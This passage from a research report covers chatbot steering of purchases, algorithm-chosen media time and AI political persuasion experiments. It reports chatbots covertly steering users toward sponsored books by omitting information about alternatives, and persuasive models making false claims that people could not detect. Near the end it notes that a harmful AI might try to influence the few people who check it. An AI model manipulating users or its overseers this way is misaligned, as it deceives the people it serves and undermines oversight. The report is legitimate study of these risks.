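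The researchers chose a fifth of the displayed books at random and treated them as sponsored. Because the choice was random, the sponsored books were no better than the rest on average, and people who ignored the promotion would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

| What people used | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
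| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made no significant difference by itself. Telling the chatbot to promote the sponsored books raised their share by 34 percentage points. The five models didn't differ significantly, so the result doesn't depend on one company's product.

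The detection score multiplies the share of people who noticed any steering by the share of the books they then named that were really sponsored. With the openly promotional chatbot, only 22.3% of people noticed any steering, but 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored, which gives the 17.9% in the table. The score was therefore low mainly because most people didn't suspect anything. Even the labels reduced the sponsored share by only 5.7 points, which could be chance.

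The chatbots rarely invented facts. They praised the sponsored books, matched them to what the person had said, and wrote an average of 67 more words about them than about the others. The tactics most strongly associated with success were attaching warnings to the other books and describing them in a flat, perfunctory way. Salvi and colleagues caution that the models chose when to use each tactic, so these associations may not be causal. Still, they suggest that a chatbot can steer people largely by omitting information about the alternatives.

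Participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. The share was about five percentage points lower after participants learned which books the chatbot had promoted. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots created real conviction. A simpler reading is that most people didn't care much which book they got, since nearly two-thirds gave up a book worth $7.40 on average for $1. Steering someone's choice of mortgage or political candidate would presumably be harder.

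The experiment also measures what chatbots do when a seller instructs them to promote something, which isn't how they normally operate. OpenAI says advertising in ChatGPT should be clearly labelled and useful. A labelled advertisement beside a neutral answer resembles the second row of the table more than the fourth, where the chatbot argued for the labelled books. But a user couldn't easily tell if a company switched from the first approach to the second.

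### AI-written posts in feeds

Language models also write some of the posts that feeds select, though there seems to be no reliable count of how many. *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Weedon, François and Ponak, 2026) describes AI-generated content as common on most social platforms. It reports on a March 2026 workshop about "slop", the low-effort, mass-produced part of that content. A well-known example is "Shrimp Jesus", a series of surreal images that spam networks spread on Facebook in 2024 to build audiences. The networks later sent those audiences to scam sites and ad-filled pages.

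Slop is hard to count because people disagree about what it is. Weedon and colleagues cite research in which professional editors judged texts for usefulness, accuracy and style, and automated tools failed to reproduce the editors' judgements reliably. Asking only whether a model wrote a post avoids the question of quality, but many posts are partly human and partly machine-written, such as one that a person drafted and a chatbot polished.

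Detection errors matter most when AI-written posts are fairly rare. If a detector's error rates are known, then

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Estimates of how many posts are AI-written depend heavily on the detector's error rates. In an invented example, a detector flags 9% of the posts in a feed, catches 90% of AI-written posts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. The true share of AI-written posts is then (9 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), or 4.7%. If the detector wrongly flags 8% of human posts instead, the true share is only 1.2%. Error rates measured on essays may not hold for two-line posts, and they change whenever people start using a new model. Even an accurate count of posts wouldn't measure exposure, because a spam network can publish thousands of images that hardly anyone sees.

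### Agents that choose on the user's behalf

A personal agent is a chatbot that can act for its user in other programs and accounts. In early December 2026, OpenAI said at a briefing on expanding these agents that more than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Fortune reported that the agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects.

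Agents make exposure, attributed share and time much harder to use as measures. Suppose a man asks an agent to buy a kettle, and it compares 200 listings and buys one. He sees one product for a few seconds, so a measure based on his time would record almost no algorithmic selection, even though software rejected the other 199. The same problem arises when an agent reads 60 emails and shows its user only four.

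To measure such choices, researchers would need a record of every option the agent retrieved, including those it rejected, in the order it found them. They would also need its instructions and a record of any payments from sellers. Salvi and colleagues point out that a system is difficult to audit without access to its objectives, constraints and logs. Researchers could get some of the evidence from test accounts, by giving an agent the same errand many times while changing one detail, such as the seller's name. But an agent with access to years of someone's email may choose differently from one with an empty inbox, so some records would have to come from real users, whose messages also contain other people's private information.

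Researchers couldn't measure the causal share from logs alone, because the man might have bought the same kettle himself. They could estimate it by taking a random sample of errands, withholding the agent's choice, having the user pick from the full list, and comparing the two choices. To test whether payment changes the agent's selection, they could randomly mark some products as sponsored, as in the book experiment. They would need to run these trials on the agents people use and repeat them after each update.

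## How much of a whole day's media is chosen by algorithms

Nobody seems to have directly measured how much of a person's daily media is chosen by algorithms. Multiplying the minutes people spend on each activity by the share of it that algorithms select gives a rough estimate. For the average American adult, the estimate is 26% to 44% if anything ranked or recommended counts, and 6% to 15% if only content from strangers counts.

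The nearest thing to a direct measurement covers only social apps. In *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024) followed 17 Android users for a week. During sampled sessions, an app took a screenshot every five seconds, and a language model sorted about 34,000 screenshots from Instagram, Facebook, Snapchat, TikTok and Reddit. When people had opened an app to browse, 36.8% of the screenshots showed posts from accounts they followed, 29.6% showed recommended posts and 5.2% showed posts that other people had shared. Most of the rest showed comments. Of the screenshots that showed posts, 41% showed recommended ones (29.6 ÷ 71.6).

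The researchers had to drop X because even human coders often couldn't tell its two feeds apart. Other logging projects capture less. In *Beyond Screen Time* (2026), for example, the logs for one of the two groups record only attempts to open certain apps. Miller (2026) reports that Stanford researchers have released free software for running screenshot studies, which should make larger ones easier.

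### Minutes per day

American adults will average 13 hours and 26 minutes of media a day in 2026, according to EMARKETER's *AI fuels more desktop use while TV keeps its sports advantage* (2026). EMARKETER, a market research firm, counts an hour spent using a phone while watching television as two hours. Time diaries, in which people report one main activity at a time, give much lower totals. PPC Land's *VAB finds video holds 51% of US leisure time* (2026) reports that people aged 15 and over spent 2 hours and 37 minutes of their 5 hours and 10 minutes of leisure watching video in 2025. Diaries miss a lot of phone use, so the estimate relies mostly on EMARKETER's figures.

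Television sets account for just over five hours of the total, according to EMARKETER's *Generative AI is the fastest-growing screen time activity*. Traditional television accounts for 2 hours and 14 minutes of that (Cramer-Flood, 2026, *US Time Spent With Media 2026*). YouTube's share of viewing on television sets was 14.2% in July, according to Nielsen's *TV Usage Kicks Usual Summer Slowdown* (2026). In August it was a record 15.8%, and other streaming had about 34% (Rijo, 2026, *YouTube gains record 15.8% of US TV time in Nielsen's August Gauge*). At those shares, five hours of viewing includes about 45 minutes of YouTube and 100 minutes of other streaming. This estimate adds 20 minutes of YouTube on phones and computers, an assumption based on British data.

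The evidence for the social media figures is weaker. *US Ad Spending vs Time Spent 2024* (2024) forecasts 36 minutes a day for Meta's platforms. S&P Global (2025) found that two-thirds of TikTok users spend more than an hour a day on it, so if a third of adults use it for an hour on average, the average across all adults is 20 minutes. The 20 minutes for X and other social apps is a guess.

Browsers and search apps take up less than 6% of smartphone time, or about 16 minutes a day, according to an estimate cited by Boston 25 News. Adding half an hour on computers brings the total for search and websites to about 45 minutes. EMARKETER puts radio at nearly 80 minutes. Its *The most interesting ways we are changing how we spend time* reports that Spotify alone averaged 16 minutes across all adults in 2024, and the estimate here assumes that all streamed audio takes about three times as long.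 EMARKETER also puts chatbots at 16 minutes, several times what OpenAI's message counts from mid-2025 suggest. Games take 24 minutes in the time diaries, and reading takes 16, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Americans age 15 and over read for an average of 16 minutes* (2026). The figure for messaging and email is also a guess.

### The estimate

The table gives minutes to the nearest five, with a low and a high selected share for each activity. The last column is the causal share, which is the time that would be lost without the algorithm.

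| Activity | Minutes | Strangers' content | Ranked or recommended | Causal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast and cable television | 135 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Netflix and other streaming | 100 | 0 | 40–80% | 4–16% |
| YouTube | 65 | 20–60% | 70–95% | 5–30% |
| Facebook and Instagram | 35 | 40–60% | 80–100% | 15–30% |
| TikTok | 20 | 50–75% | 75–90% | 15–50% |
| X and other social apps | 20 | 20–40% | 50–90% | 10–30% |
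| Search and websites | 45 | 0 | 20–60% | 0–10% |
| Messaging and email | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Radio | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Streamed music and podcasts | 50 | 0–20% | 10–50% | 0–10% |
| Games | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reading | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chatbots | 15 | 0 | 100% | 0–100% |
| **Total minutes** | **635** | **41–93** | **168–280** | **18–87** |
| **Share of the day** | | **6–15%** | **26–44%** | **3–14%** |

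The high estimate for streaming is Netflix's own figure of 80%, and the low estimate assumes that half of that is people resuming something they had already started. Nothing on Netflix counts as strangers' content because viewers pick each title and follow no accounts. On YouTube, about 70% of viewing comes from recommendations, but an unknown part of that is videos from channels people subscribe to, so the range for strangers' videos is very wide. The high estimate of YouTube's ranked share also includes search results.

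The low estimate for strangers' content on Facebook and Instagram comes from Meta's figures for Reels and unconnected posts. On TikTok, 73% of views come from the For You page, and the low estimate allows for some of those videos being from accounts the user follows. The shares for search, websites and audio are guesses, because none of the studies of these activities measured time. Chatbot text counts as selected by an algorithm because the chatbot writes all of it, but it doesn't count as strangers' content because it answers the user's question.

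The causal column is the least reliable. The Netflix figures come from the company's statistical model. For Facebook and Instagram, the low figure comes from an experiment that replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, and the high figure comes from one that withheld Reels. There are no such experiments for YouTube or TikTok, so their ranges are loosely based on Meta's. For chatbots, the low figure is based on the assumption that people would otherwise have spent the same time searching. The high figure is based on EMARKETER's view that AI tools added screen time without reducing time on other media.

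Adding up the causal minutes also ignores movement between services, so the loss to the whole day would be smaller than the total suggests.

### The assumptions that matter most

The ranked share depends most on which activities are counted in the day. Without broadcast television, radio and reading, the day shrinks to 405 minutes and the ranked share rises to 41–69%. EMARKETER's full 13 hours and 26 minutes also includes shopping, maps, fitness apps and other activities missing from the table. If algorithms chose none of what people saw in that extra time, the ranked share would fall to 21–35%.

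Resumed programmes are the next source of uncertainty. The low and high totals for ranked media differ by 112 minutes, and 40 of those depend on how much streaming counts as recommended. For strangers' content, YouTube accounts for 26 of the 52 minutes between the low and high estimates, so YouTube data on how much recommended viewing goes to channels people don't subscribe to would narrow the estimate more than any other single number.

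Errors in the minutes for a single service matter less. MediaPost's *Streaming Viewing Estimate* (2024) gives an average of 51 minutes a day for YouTube's adult users. The table uses 65, which relies partly on Nielsen figures that include children. Using 51 would lower the ranked share by about one point. Cutting chatbots to 5 minutes would have a similar effect.

The ranked share is slightly lower, at 23–39%, when British video figures replace the American ones. People in the UK watched 4 hours and 30 minutes of television and video a day at home in 2024, 56% of it broadcast, according to *Tuning into YouTube* (2025) by Ofcom, the communications regulator. Ofcom's *Media Nations 2026 UK report* (2026) puts YouTube at 41 minutes a day, 19 of them on television sets.

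### A student and a pensioner

Time spent online varies widely by age. In the UK, people aged 18 to 24 spend 6 hours and 20 minutes online a day, compared with 3 hours and 20 minutes for those over 65, according to Mediaworks (2025).

The next table repeats the calculation for two hypothetical Americans, a 20-year-old female student and a 75-year-old retired person. AAP's *Digital 2026* (2025) reports that women aged 16 to 24 spend 3 hours and 40 minutes a day on social and video platforms, and the table uses this as the total for the student's YouTube and social apps. The minutes for games and reading come from time diaries for the youngest and oldest groups, reported in NewsNation's *Americans spending less time reading, survey finds*. Most of the other entries are assumptions, and the shares chosen by algorithms are the same as before.

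| | Aged 20 | Aged 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast and cable television | 20 | 300 |
| Netflix and other streaming | 90 | 60 |
| YouTube | 90 | 25 |
| Facebook and Instagram | 50 | 25 |
| TikTok | 60 | 5 |
| X and other social apps | 20 | 5 |
| Search and websites | 40 | 40 |
| Messaging and email | 45 | 20 |
| Radio | 20 | 90 |
| Streamed music and podcasts | 90 | 10 |
| Games | 80 | 25 |
| Reading | 10 | 45 |
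| Chatbots | 30 | 5 |
| **Total minutes** | **645** | **655** |
| **Strangers' content** | **11–24%** | **3–6%** |
| **Ranked or recommended** | **37–59%** | **12–21%** |
| **Causal share** | **4–21%** | **1–6%** |

Algorithms choose about three times as much of the student's daily media as of the pensioner's. The gap is larger for content from strangers, at about four times, mainly because the student spends an hour on TikTok. Older people may be closing the gap on YouTube, as Rijo reports that people aged 50 and over increased their YouTube viewing on television sets by 9% in August 2026.

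### Politics takes up a few minutes

Most of what algorithms select has nothing to do with politics. *Most political content on smartphones appears in brief, fleeting bursts* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that Daniel Muise and colleagues recorded the phones of 115 American adults for two weeks and collected almost five million screenshots. About 93,000 of them, slightly under 2%, showed political content. Participants' screens were on for an average of 4.6 hours a day, so politics took up about five minutes of that. It mostly appeared for a few seconds at a time, and most of it came from neither news outlets nor social media.

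If 2% of everything in the main table is political, the average adult's daily political content comes to:

- 3 to 6 minutes that an algorithm ranked or recommended
- 1 to 2 minutes from strangers
- between 20 seconds and 2 minutes that the person would not have spent without the algorithm.

Television supplies more. Cable news made up nearly a quarter of American cable viewing in October 2025 (Nielsen, 2025). Cable accounts for about 19% of viewing on television sets, so cable news comes to roughly 14 minutes a day. Human editors choose what goes into it. Not all of it is politics, but the figure leaves out broadcast news.

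A flat 2% is crude because the share of political content varies by platform and by person. About half of the posts in the X experiment were political, so someone who spends half an hour a day on X might see 15 minutes of politics there. For chatbots, the 3.9% of conversations that touch on politics would be about half a minute a day. Many of Muise's participants saw a few seconds of political content a day, while one averaged more than an hour. In Zaller's model, people who see that much would tend to be hard to persuade.

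Four minutes a day adds up to about 24 hours a year, far longer than the sessions in most persuasion experiments. However, screenshots can't show how much of that time people were paying attention.

### A high share doesn't predict a large effect on opinions

The evidence doesn't show that the services where algorithms select the most content also change opinions the most, so the share attributed to algorithms doesn't seem to be a good guide to influence.

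| Service | Attributed share | What researchers compared | Effect on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix | about 80% of hours | Better and worse recommenders | Not measured |
| TikTok | 73% of views | Feeds of test accounts | Not measured |
| YouTube | over 70% of watch time | Slanted and balanced suggestions, for up to 30 minutes | None detected |
| Facebook and Instagram | nearly all, if ranking counts | Usual and altered feeds, for three months | None detected |
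| X | 76% of participants used the ranked feed | Ranked and chronological feeds, for seven weeks | 0.12 standard deviations when switched on, none detected when switched off |
| Google Search | all results | Results shown and results chosen | Not measured |
| Chatbots | all text | Researching a topic with a chatbot or a search engine | No clear difference |

Nobody has measured effects on opinion at Netflix or TikTok, two of the services where algorithms choose the largest shares of what people see. Facebook and X both rank most of what their users see, but only the experiment on X found a change in opinion.

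Differences between the experiments could explain much of that disagreement. In the X experiment, opinions moved only when the algorithm was switched on, a change the Facebook trials didn't test. X's feed also contained far more politics. The X researchers checked whether survey answers had become more conservative, while the Meta studies focused on polarisation, the distance between the two sides. If a feed moved Democrats and Republicans equally far to the right, the X survey would detect the shift, but a measure of polarisation would show no change.

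Leaving Facebook reduced polarisation on issues in 2018 but not in 2020. The attributed share can't explain this difference either, because Facebook ranked about the same share of the feed in both years.

The chatbot trial compared two systems that both select information, so similar results could mean that both influence people equally.

### What a count of minutes leaves out

A minute of background television counts the same as a minute spent reading a chatbot's answer. EMARKETER analyst Max Willens points out that people use chatbots actively but may leave a podcast on while they wash the dishes. Weighting minutes by attention would probably raise chatbots' share and lower radio's, but no survey provides reliable weights.

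Measuring media use in minutes also doesn't show how many separate messages people see. Twenty minutes of TikTok at 30 seconds a video is 40 videos, while 135 minutes of television may be only three or four programmes. Algorithms therefore select a much larger share of the items people see than of their viewing time. If brief, repeated messages influence people more than a single long one, the table understates algorithms' role.

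The table also counts messages from friends as not chosen by algorithms. But if someone finds a video on their For You page and sends it to a friend, an algorithm helped choose what the friend sees. If half of the 30 minutes for messaging and email went to things that friends had found in feeds, the ranked total would rise by 15 minutes, or about two percentage points.

Researchers have difficulty separating these routes even when a platform cooperates. *Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025) describes an experiment on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, where users can endorse articles for their friends to see. The app lists endorsed articles with the newest first, and the researchers kept them out of the pool from which the algorithm made its recommendations. That separated the two sources for the recipient, but a friend might still have first found an article through an algorithm. Tracing such a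 chain would require a record of how each person in it found the article, and logs don't include in-person conversations.

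## AI persuaders: how much they change minds, and how hard it is to reach people

In experiments where people are paid to talk to a chatbot told to argue for a policy, their opinions move by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, at least for a few minutes. Using X's algorithmic feed for seven weeks moved people's policy priorities by 4.7 points. But when another team advertised a persuasive chatbot conversation on Meta's apps and offered a dollar for it, fewer than 1% of the people who saw the ad sent the chatbot more than one message.

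The first result is the average effect of a message on the people who received it. In Zaller's terms, it measures acceptance, while the second result measures reception.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with several kinds of human persuader. Its four experiments covered 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. The persuasive effect is the difference between a group's final ratings and the control group's, adjusted for initial ratings.

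The researchers recruited skilled human persuaders and gave them reasons to try hard. One group was 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals themselves, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and earned bonuses for doing well. Another group was the top performers from a tournament among 1,154 ordinary people. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically had about 10,000 conversations with the public.

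| Persuader | Number of people | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Best tournament performers | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | | 13 to 14 |

AI's estimated persuasive effect is 13.9 points in the first two experiments and about 12.9 when the third is included. Both estimates are higher than those for every human group. The most persuasive individual human in the first two experiments had an estimated effect of 9.9 points. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group.

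This is strong evidence about typed conversations between strangers, but weaker evidence about persuasion in general. Canvassers normally talk to people face to face, where a friendly manner may count for more and typing speed doesn't matter. People may also respond quite differently to someone they already know and trust. In addition, the software blocked pasting so that no human could use an AI's answer, which may have slowed the debaters by making them type out any arguments they had prepared.

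### Why the AI won

The AI models wrote an average of 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To test how much length and speed mattered, Hackenburg's team limited some of the AI models to about 55 words per message and made them wait about 92 seconds before replying. These models' effect fell by 4.2 points, and they did no better than the coached debaters (95% confidence interval for the difference −1.7 to +1.6).

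The coaching itself did little. Over two four-hour sessions, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI, saw which of their earlier conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They then wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but the improvement in their results could easily be due to chance.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won because it gave more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without limits and about 12 with them. When the researchers averaged the results for each of 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. This suggests that a false claim helped about as much as a true one. Participants were also bad at spotting false claims, as the share of a persuader's claims that were wrong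 had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

But the limits reduced speed, length and number of claims together, so the experiment can't show which of the three mattered. A long, instant reply may persuade people partly because it gives them little time to think of objections.

An earlier experiment also suggested that information makes AI persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), co-written by Hackenburg and published in *Science*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Extra training for persuasion raised a model's effect by as much as 51%, and a better prompt raised it by as much as 27%. At most, then, a 10-point effect would rise to about 15 points with the training or about 13 with the prompt. Larger models and personalised arguments made less difference. The most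 persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025).

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested the same information prompt that had worked best in the *Science* study, but found that it made no difference on average across all the models. It seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4.5 a little (20.3 points with the prompt, 17.4 without) and hurt GPT-5 a lot (11.0 with, 20.4 without). These points are percentages of people who support a policy, so they aren't directly comparable with points on Hackenburg's scale.

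When another model rated 4,790 of the conversations, citing named sources and numbers had no significant association with persuasion. Suggesting an action, such as signing a petition, had the strongest association. The persuasion may have come first, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest a petition to someone who has already changed their mind. The disagreement over information is unresolved, but it matters to anyone hoping to make chatbots less persuasive by limiting the length of their answers.

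### What is left after ten months

In September 2026, Hackenburg's team asked the participants to rate the proposals again. For the three experiments on opinions, 2,782 people did so, five to ten months after their conversations (median ten months).

| | Straight after the conversation | At follow-up | 95% confidence interval at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

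About one-seventh of the AI's effect remained. That is still surprising after a single conversation of about 15 minutes, and it makes it harder to argue that participants had only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But the lower end of the interval is close to zero, and the team had preregistered the main experiments but not this analysis.

Other data suggest that most of the loss happens early. In one experiment for Chen and colleagues' 2025 framework, a chatbot raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition by about 13 percentage points, but five weeks later the increase had shrunk to about 5 points. If opinions had kept returning at that rate, almost nothing would have remained after ten months. The comparison is loose because the two experiments covered different countries and issues and measured opinion differently, but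 it fits a pattern in which most people soon drift back while a few keep their new view.

Nobody has tested what happens when people have many such conversations. If each one had a lasting effect of 2 points and these effects added up, monthly conversations would shift views by 24 points in a year. If later conversations mostly repeated arguments from the first, the total might stay near 2 points.

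### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

The risk from AI depends on whether it changes minds better than the methods political campaigns already use. In 2025, it apparently didn't. Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with real advocacy videos in two experiments with 10,417 Americans. In the first, a three-minute video of a teacher talking about his undocumented students was about as persuasive as a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both immediately and after five weeks. In the second, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage.

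Newer models did better. In August 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le tested four of them on the tuition question. Conversations raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video, and all four models beat the video. On the minimum wage, the average was 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for the video. This comparison is less reliable because a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, and the researchers had to estimate its effect by adjusting a result from their earlier study.

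In a second experiment that November, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4 on people who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position. The effects ranged from 11.8 points for Grok to 18.7 for Claude. The chatbots were much more persuasive when arguing for the liberal side of each issue. The researchers can't tell whether the models argue that side better or whether the conservatives in the sample were easier to persuade.

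All of these effects were measured immediately afterwards, so it isn't clear whether the newer models' advantage over advertisements lasts. A conversation also takes far more of a person's time. The typical one in August had seven turns, in which the chatbot wrote 614 words. If that took five minutes (an assumed figure) and the video took 45 seconds, the chatbot moved about 4 people in 100 per minute of attention, and the video moved 18. A campaign would do better to use the chatbot if it has a willing listener, but might do better with the video if it has to compete for every minute.

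### The price of a changed mind

Chen and colleagues went on to estimate what each method would cost outside a survey. The calculation is

cost per vote = cost of reaching one person ÷ share of people reached who change their minds

For the second number, they used the increase of about 5 percentage points that both the chatbot and the three-minute video still showed after five weeks. They tried three ways of getting people to talk to a chatbot:

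| Method | Cost per conversation | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement on Meta's apps | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 payment to the user | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paying people on Prolific, a site for research volunteers | $2.39 | $48 |

For the first row, advertisements cost $199.74 and brought in 55 conversations, or $3.63 each. Running the model added about 5 cents per conversation, bringing the total to $3.68. Dividing that by 0.05 gives $74.

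The video advertisements were YouTube ads that viewers can't skip. Campaign professionals put their price at $50 per thousand views, or 5 cents each. If 5% of viewers changed their minds, each vote would cost $1. But people on YouTube may look away or turn down the sound, whereas the researchers told survey participants to pay close attention. They asked 12 experts how much of the survey effect would survive in real life. The estimates ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used the lowest estimate, which reduced a 5% effect to 0.05% and raised the cost to $100 per vote.

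They made no such deduction for chatbots. The published comparison, $48 to $74 against $100, therefore assumes that an advertisement loses 99% of its effect outside the survey and a conversation loses none. Applying the experts' range to both methods gives a very different picture:

| Share of the survey effect that survives | Advertisement, per vote | Chatbot, per vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $4,780 to $7,360 |
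| 14% | $7 | $341 to $526 |
| 60% | $1.67 | $80 to $123 |
| 100% | $1 | $48 to $74 |

In every row, the chatbot costs about 50 to 75 times as much as the advertisement, because a conversation costs $2.39 to $3.68 and a view costs 5 cents. The chatbot is cheaper only if its cost in the bottom row is compared with the advertisement's cost in the top row.

There are reasons to treat chatbots and advertisements differently. Someone who types replies to a chatbot must be paying at least some attention. The 5% for advertisements comes from a three-minute video, much longer than most campaigns use. Chen and colleagues note that field experiments often find campaigns have very little effect and that experts tend to overestimate persuasion, so 1% may be closer to the truth than 14%.

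Even then, the chatbot could easily lose its advantage. If advertisements cost $100 per vote, a conversation has to keep about half to three-quarters of its survey effect to be cheaper. In the study, people who came through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than the survey participants had. If advertisements keep 14% of their effect and cost $7 per vote, a conversation would need to leave a lasting change in 33 to 52 of every 100 people to match that cost. Newer models have improved, with about 1.5 times the effect of a video on immigration, but that improvement is far too small to make up the difference.

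The price of advertising is uncertain too. Google's figures were $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views, rather than $50. At those prices, advertising would cost $5 to $16 per vote even if only 1% of the survey effect remained.

### How many people would talk to it

Chatbots also run short of willing listeners. The Meta advertisement that offered $1 appeared to 8,253 people. Of these, 102 sent the chatbot at least one message, and 73 sent two or more. That is 0.88% of the people who saw it. If a campaign showed the same advertisement to 130 million Americans, about half of all adults, then

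130,000,000 × (73 ÷ 8,253) × 0.05 ≈ 57,000 votes

The estimate is based on the behaviour of 73 people. Chance alone could put the result anywhere between about 44,000 and 71,000. It may also be too high, because the advertisements came from a university, which people tend to trust more than they trust a campaign.

The estimate of votes also defines a conversation more strictly than the cost calculation does. It counts only people who sent at least two messages, while the $53 per vote for this method counts all 102 people who sent any. Counting only the 73 who sent at least two raises the cost to about $73 per vote.

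By comparison, YouTube told the researchers that a month of advertising would reach 42 million people. That would produce 21,000 votes at the pessimistic rate of 0.05%, or 294,000 at the experts' median. For every million people who see it, the YouTube advertisement produces 500 votes at the pessimistic rate and 7,000 at the median, compared with about 440 for the Meta advertisement. Even if a conversation is a hundred times as effective as a view, the chatbot loses that advantage because so few people start one. Prolific is cheaper, but its 110,000 active American users would yield only about 5,500 votes.

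These costs apply to a campaign that has to persuade strangers to start a conversation. A company whose chatbot people already use every day wouldn't have that expense.

### Points on a scale are not votes

In this cost estimate, a "vote" is one more person who agrees, five weeks later, that illegal immigrants should pay in-state tuition. That person might live in a state where the issue isn't on the ballot, might not vote, or might care more about taxes. A real vote would therefore cost more than any of these figures.

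Points on Hackenburg's scale translate even less directly into votes. An average shift of 13 points could mean that everyone moved by 13, or that a quarter of people moved by 52 and the rest not at all. People change sides only if they cross the midpoint, so someone who goes from 20 to 33 still opposes the policy, and someone who goes from 70 to 83 already supported it.

Preferences between candidates seem harder to change than opinions on policy. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study in *Nature* in which more than 2,000 people talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the chatbot supporting Harris had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, though most of them presumably still preferred Trump. People have many reasons for their opinion of a well-known candidate, and an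 argument about one of them leaves the others in place.

Chatbots can change what people do, at least when little is at stake. In Hackenburg's fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, while talking to a canvasser whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years raised it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, when everyone got another £1 to divide, neither effect was detectable. Giving away part of a small bonus a few minutes after a conversation is also much easier than going to vote weeks later.

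Large shifts in opinion don't guarantee large changes in behaviour either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite their earlier work, which found that a chatbot's effects on opinions and on political action could be uncorrelated. Dense factual arguments, which changed opinions most, were less effective at getting people to act.

### Why reach varies more than persuasiveness

Ben Tappin of the London School of Economics, who worked on Hackenburg's experiments, argues that research on digital persuasion has focused too much on how persuasive messages are and too little on how many people see them. In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025), he accepts that both matter but argues that reach varies far more in practice. The most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive content is rarely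 ten times as persuasive as the average. An ordinary message with a huge audience therefore usually has more effect than a very persuasive one with an ordinary audience.

Some invented numbers show the difference:

| Post | People who see it | Share persuaded | People persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| Three times as persuasive | 1,000 | 3% | 30 |
| Ordinary, but widely seen | 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 |

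To match the last post without a bigger audience, the first would have to persuade everyone who saw it. Any further gain would have to come from reaching more people, which has no practical limit.

In Hackenburg's results, the best AI models changed opinions in typed conversations roughly three times as much as ordinary people with no preparation did. An ordinary person who could reach three times as many people would therefore change opinions by about as much in total as the AI. Software can hold thousands of conversations at once and a person can't, so AI removes one of the limits on reach, but whoever uses it must still find people who want to talk.

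Tappin's argument depends on typical content being reasonably persuasive. If an ordinary advertisement persuades only 0.05% of viewers, a conversation that persuades 5% is a hundred times as persuasive, and persuasiveness can then vary as much as reach does. The 1% assumption in the costing creates this situation. Whether the argument applies to chatbots therefore depends partly on how persuasive real advertisements are, which is the least certain number in the costing.

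When a persuader needs to convince only a few people, reach matters less, and success depends almost entirely on how much each exposure changes their minds. A lobbyist trying to persuade twelve committee members gains nothing by reaching a million other people, and a fraudster may need only one victim. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that an AI system with harmful goals might try to influence the few people responsible for checking it.

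Making a message more persuasive can also reduce its reach. Tappin points out in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026) that the conversations in most of these experiments last five to ten minutes, and many more people will sit through a 15-second advertisement. A longer conversation might persuade each person more but drive others away.

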